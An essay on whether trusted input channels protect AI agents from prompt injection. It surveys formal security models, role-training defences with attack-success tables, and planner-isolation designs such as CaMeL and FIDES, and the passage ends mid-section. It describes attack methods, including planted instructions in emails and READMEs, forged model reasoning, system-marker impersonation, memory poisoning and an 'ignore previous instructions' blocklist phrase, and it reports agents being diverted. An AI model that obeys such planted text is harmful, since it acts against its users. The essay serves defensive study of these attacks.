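# Does a trusted input channel remove an AI agent's attack surface or move it?

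## What a trusted channel is and what it can guarantee

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by acting and reading the results. In most current agents a large language model picks the actions. It reads an instruction, calls a tool such as a database, a web browser or a payment system, reads what comes back, and goes on until the task is done. The agent's policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on attacking agents in order to harden them, gives the standard formal picture. Before step $k$ the agent holds a context

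$$H_k = (s, q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{k-1}, o_{k-1}),$$

where $s$ is the operator's standing instructions, $q$ is the user's request, and the $a$'s and $o$'s are the earlier actions and the observations that followed them. The policy $\pi$ turns this context into probabilities over possible next actions, and the agent draws one.

An AI agent bases its decisions on information from channels such as message fields, tool responses, database records and sensors. Strangers can write to some of these channels, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent does something its user did not intend. For example, an attacker can put instructions in an email that they know an agent will read. The attack works because the model receives instructions and material as one sequence of text. An application can state which part is which,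 but the model still computes its next word from both, as Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *AgentSecBench*. As a result, the agent cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from planted ones, which *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls "attribution confusion".

Many defences use grounding, which means making the decision depend on something the attacker cannot change, or checking the decision against it. A trusted channel is one that the defender assumes a stated attacker cannot influence. Nothing in the data itself guarantees that this assumption holds.

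Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles refunds. The shop is the user, and its standing request is to refund customers who have sent their goods back. For each order, the agent reads the customer's email, which is untrusted because it can contain anything, and the shop's returns record, a database that is trusted because only warehouse staff write to it. The attacker is a customer who wants a refund without returning the goods.

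### Invariance

Write $t$ for the content of the trusted channel, and $u$ and $v$ for any two things the attacker might put in the untrusted one. The policy is invariant if

$$\pi(\cdot \mid t, u) = \pi(\cdot \mid t, v) \quad \text{for all } t, u, v.$$

Every action then has the same probability whatever the attacker writes. If the record contains no return for an order, the customer has the same chance of a refund whether their email is polite, furious or contains the line "refund approved by management". The easiest way to get this property is to keep the email away from the part of the system that decides on refunds. Even the order number has to come from the customer's account, because an order number taken from the email would let the attacker choose which record the agent looks up. A model that reads both the record and the email under a stern warning may pass most tests, but its construction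 doesn't guarantee this property.

An agent that was invariant in everything would be useless, since it could not answer the customer's question. The shop needs invariance for the payment but can let the email influence the reply. *PROVISO* (2026) similarly allows external observations to supply values to an action but not to change the objective. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* sets a weaker requirement, that the agent's judgement not vary with manipulation irrelevant to the task. This does not protect the shop if a customer falsely claims that "the kettle arrived cracked", because that claim is relevant to a refund.

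Alpay and Alpay give a version with a tolerance, $\epsilon$. They fix a forbidden event and specify what information the untrusted content may pass on. They then require that the event's probability differ by at most $\epsilon$ between an attacker's content and harmless content that passes on the same information. With $\epsilon = 0$ and no information allowed through, this is roughly the equation above, applied to one event.

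### Noninterference and integrity levels

The idea is over forty years old. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called it noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group sees. To make this exact, they take any sequence $w$ of commands by anyone, delete the commands that are supposed to have no effect, and compare outputs:

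$$[[w]]_x = [[P_{G,A}(w)]]_x.$$

Here $P_{G,A}(w)$ is the sequence without the commands in set $A$ that members of group $G$ issued, and $\cdot_x$ is what user $x$ sees at the end. The equation must hold for every sequence and for every $x$ in the protected group. In one of their examples, if the commands to create, write, modify and delete a file do not interfere with $x$, nobody can use those commands to change what $x$ reads from it. If the file did not exist at the start, $x$ will still find no file, whatever the others have done.

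The integrity model that carries Kenneth Biba's name comes from a report he wrote for the US Air Force, MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Under its strict policy every program and every file has an integrity level. A program may read only at its own level or above, and may write only at its own level or below. Suppose information travels along a chain in which program $p_i$ reads file $f_i$ and writes file $f_{i+1}$. Then

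$$\text{level}(f_{i+1}) \le \text{level}(p_i) \le \text{level}(f_i)$$

at every link, so nothing from a low file ever ends up in a higher one. For the shop this means that a program with the power to pay may not read the email. A gentler policy in the same report, the low-water mark, lets the program read the email but then drops its level, after which it can no longer pay. Biba found this awkward in practice, since a program could strip itself of access it needed and recover only by starting again.

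Two of his caveats carry over to AI agents. First, integrity in his sense means keeping to a code of behaviour, whether or not the code is any good. Likewise, an agent that pays every claim it receives is perfectly invariant, even if paying them all is a bad policy. Second, the proof protects information only to the extent that somebody has assigned the levels properly.

### Why one protected step is not enough

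Invariance concerns a single decision with the trusted input held fixed, whereas noninterference compares whole histories. The difference matters as soon as the attacker can do anything besides write the email. Let $\sigma$ stand for everything the customer does, and suppose the payment decision is invariant, so that it depends only on the record $t$. Then

$$P(\text{refund} \mid \sigma) = \sum_t P(t \mid \sigma)\, \pi(\text{refund} \mid t).$$

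Invariance removes the customer's influence from the second factor but not from the first. If the warehouse logs a return whenever it scans a returns label, a customer can post back an empty box, the warehouse will truthfully record a return, and the agent will pay whatever the email says. The refund would be independent of $\sigma$ only if the distribution of the record were the same whatever the customer did. In a longer interaction, this would have to hold for every trusted input at every step.

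Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out which conditions on single steps do add up to protection of the whole. His version of the "unwinding theorem" needs all of these:

- Output consistency: two states that look the same to the protected party produce the same output for it.
- Step consistency: two states that look the same to it still look the same after the same action.
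- Local respect for the policy: an action by someone who must not interfere leaves the protected party's view unchanged.

The refund agent's view is the returns record, so for this agent invariance amounts to output consistency, meaning that it gives the same output whenever the record is the same. The empty box violates local respect, which requires that the customer's actions leave the agent's view unchanged, because the customer's action changes the record.

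Step consistency can fail too, typically through memory. Suppose an agent keeps notes on customers, and an email on Monday leads it to note that one customer has standing approval. Nothing visible changes until Thursday, when the agent reads the note and treats it as its own earlier judgement. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) tested such attacks. Adding safety principles to the system prompt made GLM-5 and Claude much less likely to accept the planted content, but made the attack worse on Qwen. Once GLM-5 and Claude had accepted the content, it took effect in at least one of five later rounds about as often as with no defence, and the agents never amended or deleted it unprompted.

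### Endorsement

Making the returns record independent of customers would not solve the shop's problem, because the record would then never contain a return. Askarov and Myers (2011) observe in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* that strict noninterference, which requires this kind of independence, is too rigid for many programs that people reasonably consider secure. The usual relaxation is endorsement, a deliberate rule that lets some untrusted information affect a protected decision. In the programming language that Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic present in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, endorsement is an explicit operation that raises the integrity level of a piece of data.

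Askarov and Myers give an example of a good endorsement. A service holds new data under embargo and releases it if the request time is later than the embargo time. The requester supplies the request time, so they can get the data early by lying. The service can fix this by checking that the supplied time is in the past before treating it as trusted. Lying then no longer helps, because a past time can be later than the embargo time only if the embargo is over.

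The warehouse scan is also an endorsement, but a much weaker one. It creates a trusted entry when a customer's labelled parcel arrives, but the parcel may not contain the returned goods. Weighing the parcel would give better evidence that the goods are inside, and opening it would give stronger evidence still.

A person can also do the endorsing. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for agents in which an untrusted value can reach a sensitive tool only after someone confirms that exact value for that exact tool. It proves that hidden untrusted content has no influence on the agent beyond what the confirmation screen displays. The proof compares two runs with identical displays and identical typing by the user, so if an attacker's text changes the display, protection depends on the person reading it. A confirmation also covers only the value and the tool, not the task,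 purpose or time, so a bank account that a clerk approves for an honest refund stays approved for a later fraudulent one.

### Four routes to a trusted channel

A channel is reachable if an attacker can influence its content, or what the agent mistakes for its content, by any of four routes.

An attacker may be able to write to the trusted channel, as when a customer gets hold of a clerk's password and enters a return. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes a design that assigns trust by the channel on which an item arrives, never by its content. The paper derives that a successful attacker must then have forged a label of origin, compromised at least two independent trusted parties, or taken over the channel through which the user authorises actions. Defenders can guard against each of these.

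The attacker may make other content look as if it came from the trusted channel. In this example, the customer leaves the database unchanged but pastes text into the email that is formatted exactly like an entry in the returns record. This works only if the agent recognises entries by their appearance, so it fails against a system that tracks where each item came from.

An attacker can change what the channel reports on, as in the empty box example. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a shift from manipulating prompts to manipulating evidence, which doesn't require the attacker to issue any instruction. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues but does not test that a system must keep trusted outcomes separate from untrusted claims about outcomes. The empty box is a hard case for this rule because the scan was a real outcome, but not the one that mattered. When several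 sensors report on the same fact, a defender can sometimes outvote the corrupted ones, within limits that can be derived from theory.

Lastly, the attacker may change the situation after the agent has read the channel. Suppose the record correctly shows that the goods have been returned and no refund has been paid. Before the agent's payment goes through, the customer phones the shop and gets a refund from a human clerk, so the customer is refunded twice. Biba's report describes an early, similar problem, in which someone verifies once that a program touches only certain named files, but the check becomes worthless when the files are renamed. His remedy was to repeat the check as often as the names could change.

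The word "trusted" tends to blur three separate properties of a record: authenticity (who sent it), integrity in the narrow sense (whether anyone altered it), and truth (whether the world is as the record describes). A digital signature helps with the first two but not with truth. In Jiang and colleagues' system, trust means "provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". The pasted entry is not authentic, and neither is the entry made with a stolen password, although every login check passes. The empty box produces an entry that is authentic, unaltered and, if it reads "parcel received", true, but this doesn't show that the parcel contained the goods. In the double refund, the record was true when the agent read it but out of date when the agent paid.

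### Removed or moved

The reachable actions are the actions that a stated attacker can bring about while the user's request stays fixed. If $\Sigma$ is the set of things the attacker can do and $D$ is the defence, then

$$R_D = \{a : P_D(a \mid \sigma) > p \text{ for some } \sigma \in \Sigma\}.$$

The small threshold $p$ is needed because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any action. Askarov and Myers define a formal concept related to this set, "attacker impact", which describes what an attacker can affect in the trusted part of a program.

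The test for any defence is to hold the attacker fixed and compare the harmful reachable actions before and after. Attack surface, meaning the inputs an attacker can use together with the harm they lead to, is removed where such actions disappear. It has moved where they remain reachable by another route. For the shop the comparison comes out like this:

| What the dishonest customer does | Model reads email and record together | Record alone decides on payment |
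|---|---|---|
| Writes an order to pay in the email | Undue refund possible | No effect on payment |
| Pastes a fake record entry into the email | Undue refund possible | No effect on payment |
| Enters a return with a stolen password | Undue refund possible | Still possible |
| Posts an empty box | Undue refund possible | Still possible |
| Collects a refund by phone before the agent pays | Second refund possible | Still possible |

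"Moved" is slightly figurative, since sending an empty box also worked before the defence. Attackers had no reason to pay for postage when an email would do. The defence does eliminate other harms. If the amount and destination of a refund come from the original order, neither an email nor an empty box can obtain ten times the price or send the money to a stranger's account. One defence can therefore remove some harmful actions and relocate others, and judging it only as a whole hides this difference.

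The verdict also depends on the attacker. The defence in the table removes the undue refund against someone who can only send email, but not against a customer with parcel tape. Myers and colleagues likewise state that their guarantees hold relative to the power they ascribe to the attacker. An evaluator who narrows $\Sigma$ to emails when adding the defence, without saying so, will find that every defence removes the whole attack surface. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) guards against this by naming a residual risk beside each defence it recommends. It also proves that a defence confined to one layer of a system gives no coverage against an attack confined to another.

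A list of the actions an attacker can reach doesn't show how much time and money each attack takes, which is one reason the list alone can't measure the remaining attack surface. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand shops in a minute, but returning an empty box takes an order, a delivery address and postage, and yields only one refund. Most shops would much rather face the empty boxes than the emails, even though the same undue refund is on the list in both cases.

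## Message roles that a model is trained to respect

The shop could instead show the model both the customer's email and the record when it decides on a refund, label the email as outside text, and rely on the model to ignore any orders in it. Most products built on language models work roughly like this. The trusted channel is a message role, a label such as "system", "user" or "tool" that software attaches to each piece of text. Developers train the model to obey some roles and not others.

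### From labels to tokens

An application gives the model's software a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A library joins them into a single string using a chat template, a fixed pattern that places markers around each message to show its role. It then converts the string into tokens, the numbered units of text that a model reads. The markers are special tokens, whose numbers the library reserves for this purpose. A customer can type the exact characters of a system message's marker in an email, but careful software deletes them or encodes them as ordinary text, so the email keeps its own role.

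*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds on this assumption and names OpenAI's Harmony library as one that meets it. An attacker can still write text that resembles a marker. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) presents a gateway that strips look-alikes such as a "system:" prefix and blocks listed phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It caught all 100 attacks in the paper's own test set and none of the 50 harmless requests. But a list of phrases can't catch an attacker who rephrases, and the paper warns against reading the result as a guarantee.

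A model treats a system message differently from an email only because it has been trained to respond to the markers that distinguish them.

### Early training methods

*StruQ* (2024) split each input into a trusted prompt and untrusted data, and fine-tuned models to follow only the instructions in the prompt. It reported security against a wide range of human-written attacks, with little loss of usefulness. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, from the same year, ranks system, developer, user and tool messages. According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the model learns to follow the higher-ranked message when two conflict. This aim is looser than StruQ's because it lets a model act on an instruction in outside text that agrees with the user's request.

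SecAlign (2025) trains on pairs of answers. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, takes a task that comes with data and plants the instruction from a second task in that data. The desired answer $y_w$ is the undefended model's answer when nothing is planted, and the undesired answer $y_l$ is its response to the planted task. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method, then makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$.

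### SecPO

Chen and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that the agent is told which text to trust. Their attacker knows the user's request, the surrounding data and the chat template, but can only add text to the untrusted part. The attacker can query the model repeatedly but can't see its weights. An attack succeeds if the model carries out the task the attacker planted.

They start from an imaginary ideal model, the oracle. Let $x_{\text{inj}}$ be an input with a planted instruction, $x_{\text{clean}}$ the same input without it, and $\pi_{\text{undef}}$ the undefended model. The oracle satisfies

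$$\pi_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}) = \pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The left-hand equality is invariance, narrowed to the planted instruction, because the rest of the data should still affect the answer. Nobody has such a model, but during training its outputs are available anyway. The developer planted the instruction, so they can take it out again and run the undefended model on what remains. Let a model's margin on an input, $M(x) = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, measure how strongly it favours the desired answer. Training then minimises the loss

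$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[M_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{inj}}) - M_{\text{undef}}(x_{\text{clean}})]\big),$$

where $M_{\text{new}}$ is the margin of the model in training, $M_{\text{undef}}$ is that of the undefended model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. DPO uses the same formula with $x_{\text{inj}}$ in both places. Both losses fall as the new model favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ by a wider margin than a reference does. DPO's reference is the undefended model reading the planted instruction, which often favours $y_l$ already, so a modest improvement is enough to make the loss small. SecPO's reference has never seen the planted instruction and has little reason to produce $y_l$, so the new model has to move much further. In one comparison, DPO pushed the log-probability of undesired answers down to about −400 and SecPO to about −700.

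The other change is to train on stronger attacks. For each example, an attacking model proposes eight planted instructions in each of 30 rounds, a judge scores how well they work on the current version of the model, and training uses the best of the 240. This took 18 hours on 16 GPUs for a model with 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues then reused the stored attacks to train a larger one, Qwen3.6-27B, with these results:

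| Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: AgentDojo (office and travel tasks), fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success: AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts per task | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Attack success: SEP (short text tasks), up to 800 adaptive attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Attack success: DTaP (1,838 varied agent tasks), fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
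| Usefulness: AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| Usefulness: average of six general benchmarks | 88.9% | 88.4% | 89.1% |

Meta-SecAlign looks nearly perfect against AgentDojo's fixed attack but offers little protection once the attacker adapts. SecPO, which uses stronger training attacks and a new loss, holds up far better. On SEP, the stronger training attacks alone cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new loss cut it to 13.3%. Neither change made the model noticeably less useful.

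The trained model still acts on outside data when the task calls for it. In one test, a user asked it to check the rating of shoes bought that day and replace them if the rating was below 4.0. It found a rating of 3.2 and bought a better-rated pair. A useful agent has to be able to do this, but anyone who can falsify ratings can then influence what it buys without giving it any instructions.

Most of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, the user wanted a Python environment repaired, and the attacker wrote in a planted README file that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran a helper program using weak cryptography, so the agent did both. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only whether that task was done would not have noticed the attack.

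### Why this is not invariance

SecPO trains the model toward invariance but doesn't guarantee it. One network still processes the trusted and untrusted text together, so both the role marker and the email's wording influence its output. Training on 19,157 examples gives the marker more influence on text like those examples, but doesn't ensure that it outweighs the wording of every text an attacker could write.

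Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role markers affect the way four open models internally represent text. They wrapped identical passages in each role's markers and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to text that sounded like a user's request but carried tool markers. On average, it gave this text a 76–88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool text.

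The researchers also ran attacks, because a classifier's reading doesn't show what a model will do. An agent with access to a secret file had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to upload the file. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model. Adding forged reasoning in the style of the model's own private reasoning raised success to 56–70%. In a related chat test, rewording the forged reasoning in a different style, with the same argument, cut success from 61% to 10%. In another 1,000 attempts, the researchers kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The success rate ranged from 2% when the classifier rated the command least like user text to 70% when it rated the command most like user text.

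The attacked models date from 2025, and newer training may have weakened the effect. But Wallace and colleagues report that an attacking model trained at OpenAI discovered forged reasoning independently, and that the technique worked on a wide range of models. In all these attacks, the software labelled the text correctly, and the attacker imitated the trusted channel without forging any special tokens.

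### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero. Their attacks all repeat one loop: propose a text, score its effect on the defended system, keep the best attempts and revise. They ran the loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internals to work out which tokens to change.
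- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures.
- Search has a language model rewrite promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per task.
- Human attackers, over 500 of them, competed for $20,000 in prizes.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or marking the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
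| Training the model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96% on Meta-SecAlign, 100% on the others |
| Filtering inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% on PIGuard, about 90% or more on the others |
| Checks the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% on MELON, 95% if the attacker knows its design |

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and models differ. RPO and Circuit Breakers also address a separate problem, users who try to get forbidden content out of a model. On 29 tasks that both people and the search method attacked, the search method succeeded on 69%, and the people as a group succeeded on all of them. Against the trained defences, the automated attacks mostly worked by impersonating system messages. Ye and colleagues later traced this imitation inside the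 models.

Leading developers have since trained against much stronger attacks. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a population of defending models that were learning at the same time, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of attempts on GPT-5.6 in a setting kept out of training. On other attacks and tasks held out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time, and Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

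The newest results come from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), in which 16 attacking agents shared notes and tested up to 320 planted texts on each of 100 tasks. They tried to make the model take a harmless but unrelated action, such as logging someone's vital signs when the user had asked to book a tutor. This isolates respect for roles, since a model can't refuse the action as dangerous. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, resisted on 87% of tasks for 150 queries and on 66% for the full budget. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three leading open-weight models, each resisted on 1%. The tests ran without Google's defences outside the model, so the results apply to the models and not the finished products.

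The attacker's skill mattered a great deal. The 87% figure came from using Argon itself as the attacker, while weaker Gemini models almost never broke it within 150 queries. An attack success rate measured this year may therefore underestimate how often next year's attackers succeed, even if the defended model stays the same. A more capable defender also does not always resist better. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised 26.3% of GPT-5's runs but 8.4% of the much smaller GPT-5-Nano's.

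### What lower attack rates are worth

Chen and colleagues reply that a model can be very robust on its own, and that this weakens the case for never relying on the model alone. Their training barely reduces the model's usefulness and can be combined with filters, sandboxes and other safeguards, which have failures of their own. It also raised the average cost of the AgentDojo attacks that succeeded from $5.92 to $34.90.

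This is worth having for any organization whose model must read emails. But a low average success rate on a single attempt can still leave a persistent attacker with good odds. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks: attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so some tasks evidently resist attack for much longer than others.

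An attacker can also still get an undue refund if a single email makes it likely enough, however many others fail. Against SecPO on AgentDojo, the search found a working text for seven of 80 tasks. For the other 73 it found none in 800 attempts, which is good evidence that such texts are hard to find but doesn't prove that none exist. Searching is also getting cheaper. Chen and colleagues' own low-cost version of the attack runs all 80 searches for under $200, an average of less than $2.50 a task. An attacker who finds a working email by practising on a copy of the shop's agent might be able to use it against every shop that uses the same model.

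Training on roles therefore makes harmful actions rarer and harder to cause, and pushes attackers to replace blunt commands with requests that look like part of the agent's task. A designer has to enforce the separation between roles outside the model to rule harmful actions out. Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attack was guaranteed to fail on most of their test tasks.

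## Planning without sight of untrusted data in CaMeL and FIDES

A model can't follow an instruction it never reads. Several designs therefore split the agent in two and keep outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison (2023) proposed the simplest version in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A planner takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages but has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between the two models.

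Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The planner sends the controller instructions to fetch the email, store it as `$VAR1`, and have the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1`. The controller pastes the email into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the answer as `$VAR2`, and notifies the planner only that the summary is ready. The planner then has the controller display `$VAR2`. If the email contains an order to delete every message in the inbox, only the quarantined model receives it, and that model can't delete anything.

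Willison let the planner read an answer directly only if the controller can verify that it is one of a fixed set of categories. The planner sees any other text only as a variable name, because a hijacked model can copy the attacker's instruction into its own output. He called the solution "pretty bad", since it makes assistants clumsier and harder to build, and a single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the planner undoes the protection.

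### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, starts from a flaw in this pattern that its inventor, Willison, admits he missed (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025). For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. A dual-model assistant plans the right steps and leaves the quarantined model to find the address. If someone has planted text in the notes, that model may return the attacker's address. The assistant then makes exactly the calls the user wanted, but sends the document to the attacker.

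CaMeL's planner turns the request into a complete program before any part of the system opens the notes. The language is a restricted form of Python, and for Bob's document the program would look roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
doc_name = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(doc_name)
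send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. It tags the notes when they arrive, and the document name and address inherit that tag because the quarantined model extracted them from the notes. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes each tool's policy as a Python function that the interpreter evaluates when the program calls the tool. The policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call before the tool runs.

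Suppose the policy allows email to known addresses and asks the user about any other. If Bob is in the address book, his real address is allowed and a planted one triggers a question. If Bob is a new contact, his real address triggers the same question. Whether real or planted, the address came from the notes and carries the same tag, so the user has to decide whether it is right.

An attacker could instead change only the document's name, so that Bob receives the salary list. A policy that checks only the recipient would allow this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a stricter policy, which forbids sending anything derived from private data to a person who isn't authorised to read it. This would block the salary list, but if Bob is authorised to read two versions of a contract, the attacker can still choose which one he gets. The protection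 of values therefore depends on the quality of the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this limitation in a passage quoted by Willison, and add that users who are asked too many questions start agreeing to everything.

### Step-by-step planning in FIDES

Writing the whole program in advance is awkward when later steps depend on what earlier ones turn up. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which a model picks a call, sees the result and picks the next. It adds labels to every message, result and variable. An integrity label is either trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and a confidentiality label lists the permitted readers. Data computed from several inputs takes the join of their labels, written $\sqcup$, which for integrity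 means

$$T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U \sqcup U = U.$$

The conversation also has a label, so once an agent has read a single email, its context is untrusted and it may no longer take sensitive actions. Biba's low-water mark policy works the same way and has the same drawback.

FIDES checks each tool result before adding it to the conversation. If a field would lower the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only a name such as `#read_emails_0.subject`. Trusted fields stay visible. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The planner can also read the variable's contents, but then the conversation takes on the variable's label.

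Restricted output types make it safer for the planner to open a variable. The planner can require the quarantined model to answer with a yes or no, or with an item from a fixed list, and the decoding software prevents any other output. FIDES records the type as part of the label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block an untrusted paragraph. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user wants the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request. The planner has the quarantined model check for a request and opens the one-word answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the details extracted into a second variable, which it passes to the calendar tool without reading. A malicious email can cause a false yes and supply the details of a false meeting, but it can't make the agent forward the inbox.

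Most of the enforcement relies on two general policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if it chose that action in a trusted context, and it may send data out only if every recipient has permission to read it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacker's tasks. The attack was a fixed text that names the tools the agent has. They compared FIDES with a basic agent loop and with a simpler planner that passes variables along but can neither open them nor question a quarantined model. All the agents in this table used GPT-4o, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks:

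| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Basic loop with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variable passing with checks | 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

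The policy checks stop the attacks even on the basic loop, and the variables help the agent complete more tasks. Averaged equally over the four settings, the basic loop with checks completes 42% of tasks and FIDES 50%, both far below the undefended agent's 84%. Without the checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because its planner could open a variable and carry on. Tool Filter, a defence in which a model discards the tools a task doesn't seem to need, let through 20.

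The loss is smaller with better models. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the checked basic loop grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, and it completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%. Both models date from 2024, so the loss with a current planner is probably smaller than the table shows.

AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, and Costa and colleagues reported zero only after inspecting the runs and discounting all three. Across the agents, they discounted attacks where a policy had blocked the call, where the policies permitted the action, and where the planted text changed what the agent wrote but not what it did. Someone who receives the altered text might well count the last kind as a successful attack.

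They also labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targets it. This tests enforcement cleanly but excludes the error of trusting the wrong field. One run shows why that matters. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, so it judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening any variable. No policy was broken, yet anyone able to make a large payment appear in the account could have triggered the same action. The tested version left out the restricted output types, so the table provides no evidence about them.

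### A planner that knows the policies

FIDES's planner isn't given the policies. It sometimes opens a variable unnecessarily, and every sensitive call after that fails. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a successor built on FIDES that puts the policies into the tool descriptions. Before opening a variable, Prudentia's planner has to write down why it needs the contents and which calls it plans to make next.

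Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a sensitive call. If the agent opens the email as untrusted text, the user must approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, that single approval is enough, but the planner then treats the entire email as trusted. An eleventh item that the user overlooked would have the same authority as the other ten.

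Kolluri and colleagues object to the way earlier papers measured the cost of such defences, which they put at up to 30% of completed tasks on AgentDojo for FIDES and CaMeL. Those papers required the secure agent to finish without any human help but let the undefended one act as if a person had approved everything. Real products such as GitHub Copilot do stop to ask. On this view the fair comparison is how much an agent gets done without approvals:

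| Agent, using o3-mini | AgentDojo tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Basic loop, asks before every consequential call | 24.3% |
| Basic loop with labels and policy checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals. I'm wary of reading these AgentDojo runs as a security test.

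 They contained no attacks, and the security claim rests on the design together with an assumption that people reject harmful calls when asked.

Kolluri and colleagues ran attacks on WASP, a benchmark with planted text on imitations of GitLab and Reddit. The attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. This was a very easy test for the design, because the user's tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the agent to read what strangers have written.

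### What the attacker can still change

Let $q$ be the user's request and $u$ the untrusted content. CaMeL's planner writes its program from $q$ and descriptions of the tools, without $u$. If the program has no branches or loops, running it produces the calls

$$f_1(x_1(u)),\; f_2(x_2(u)),\; \ldots,\; f_n(x_n(u)).$$

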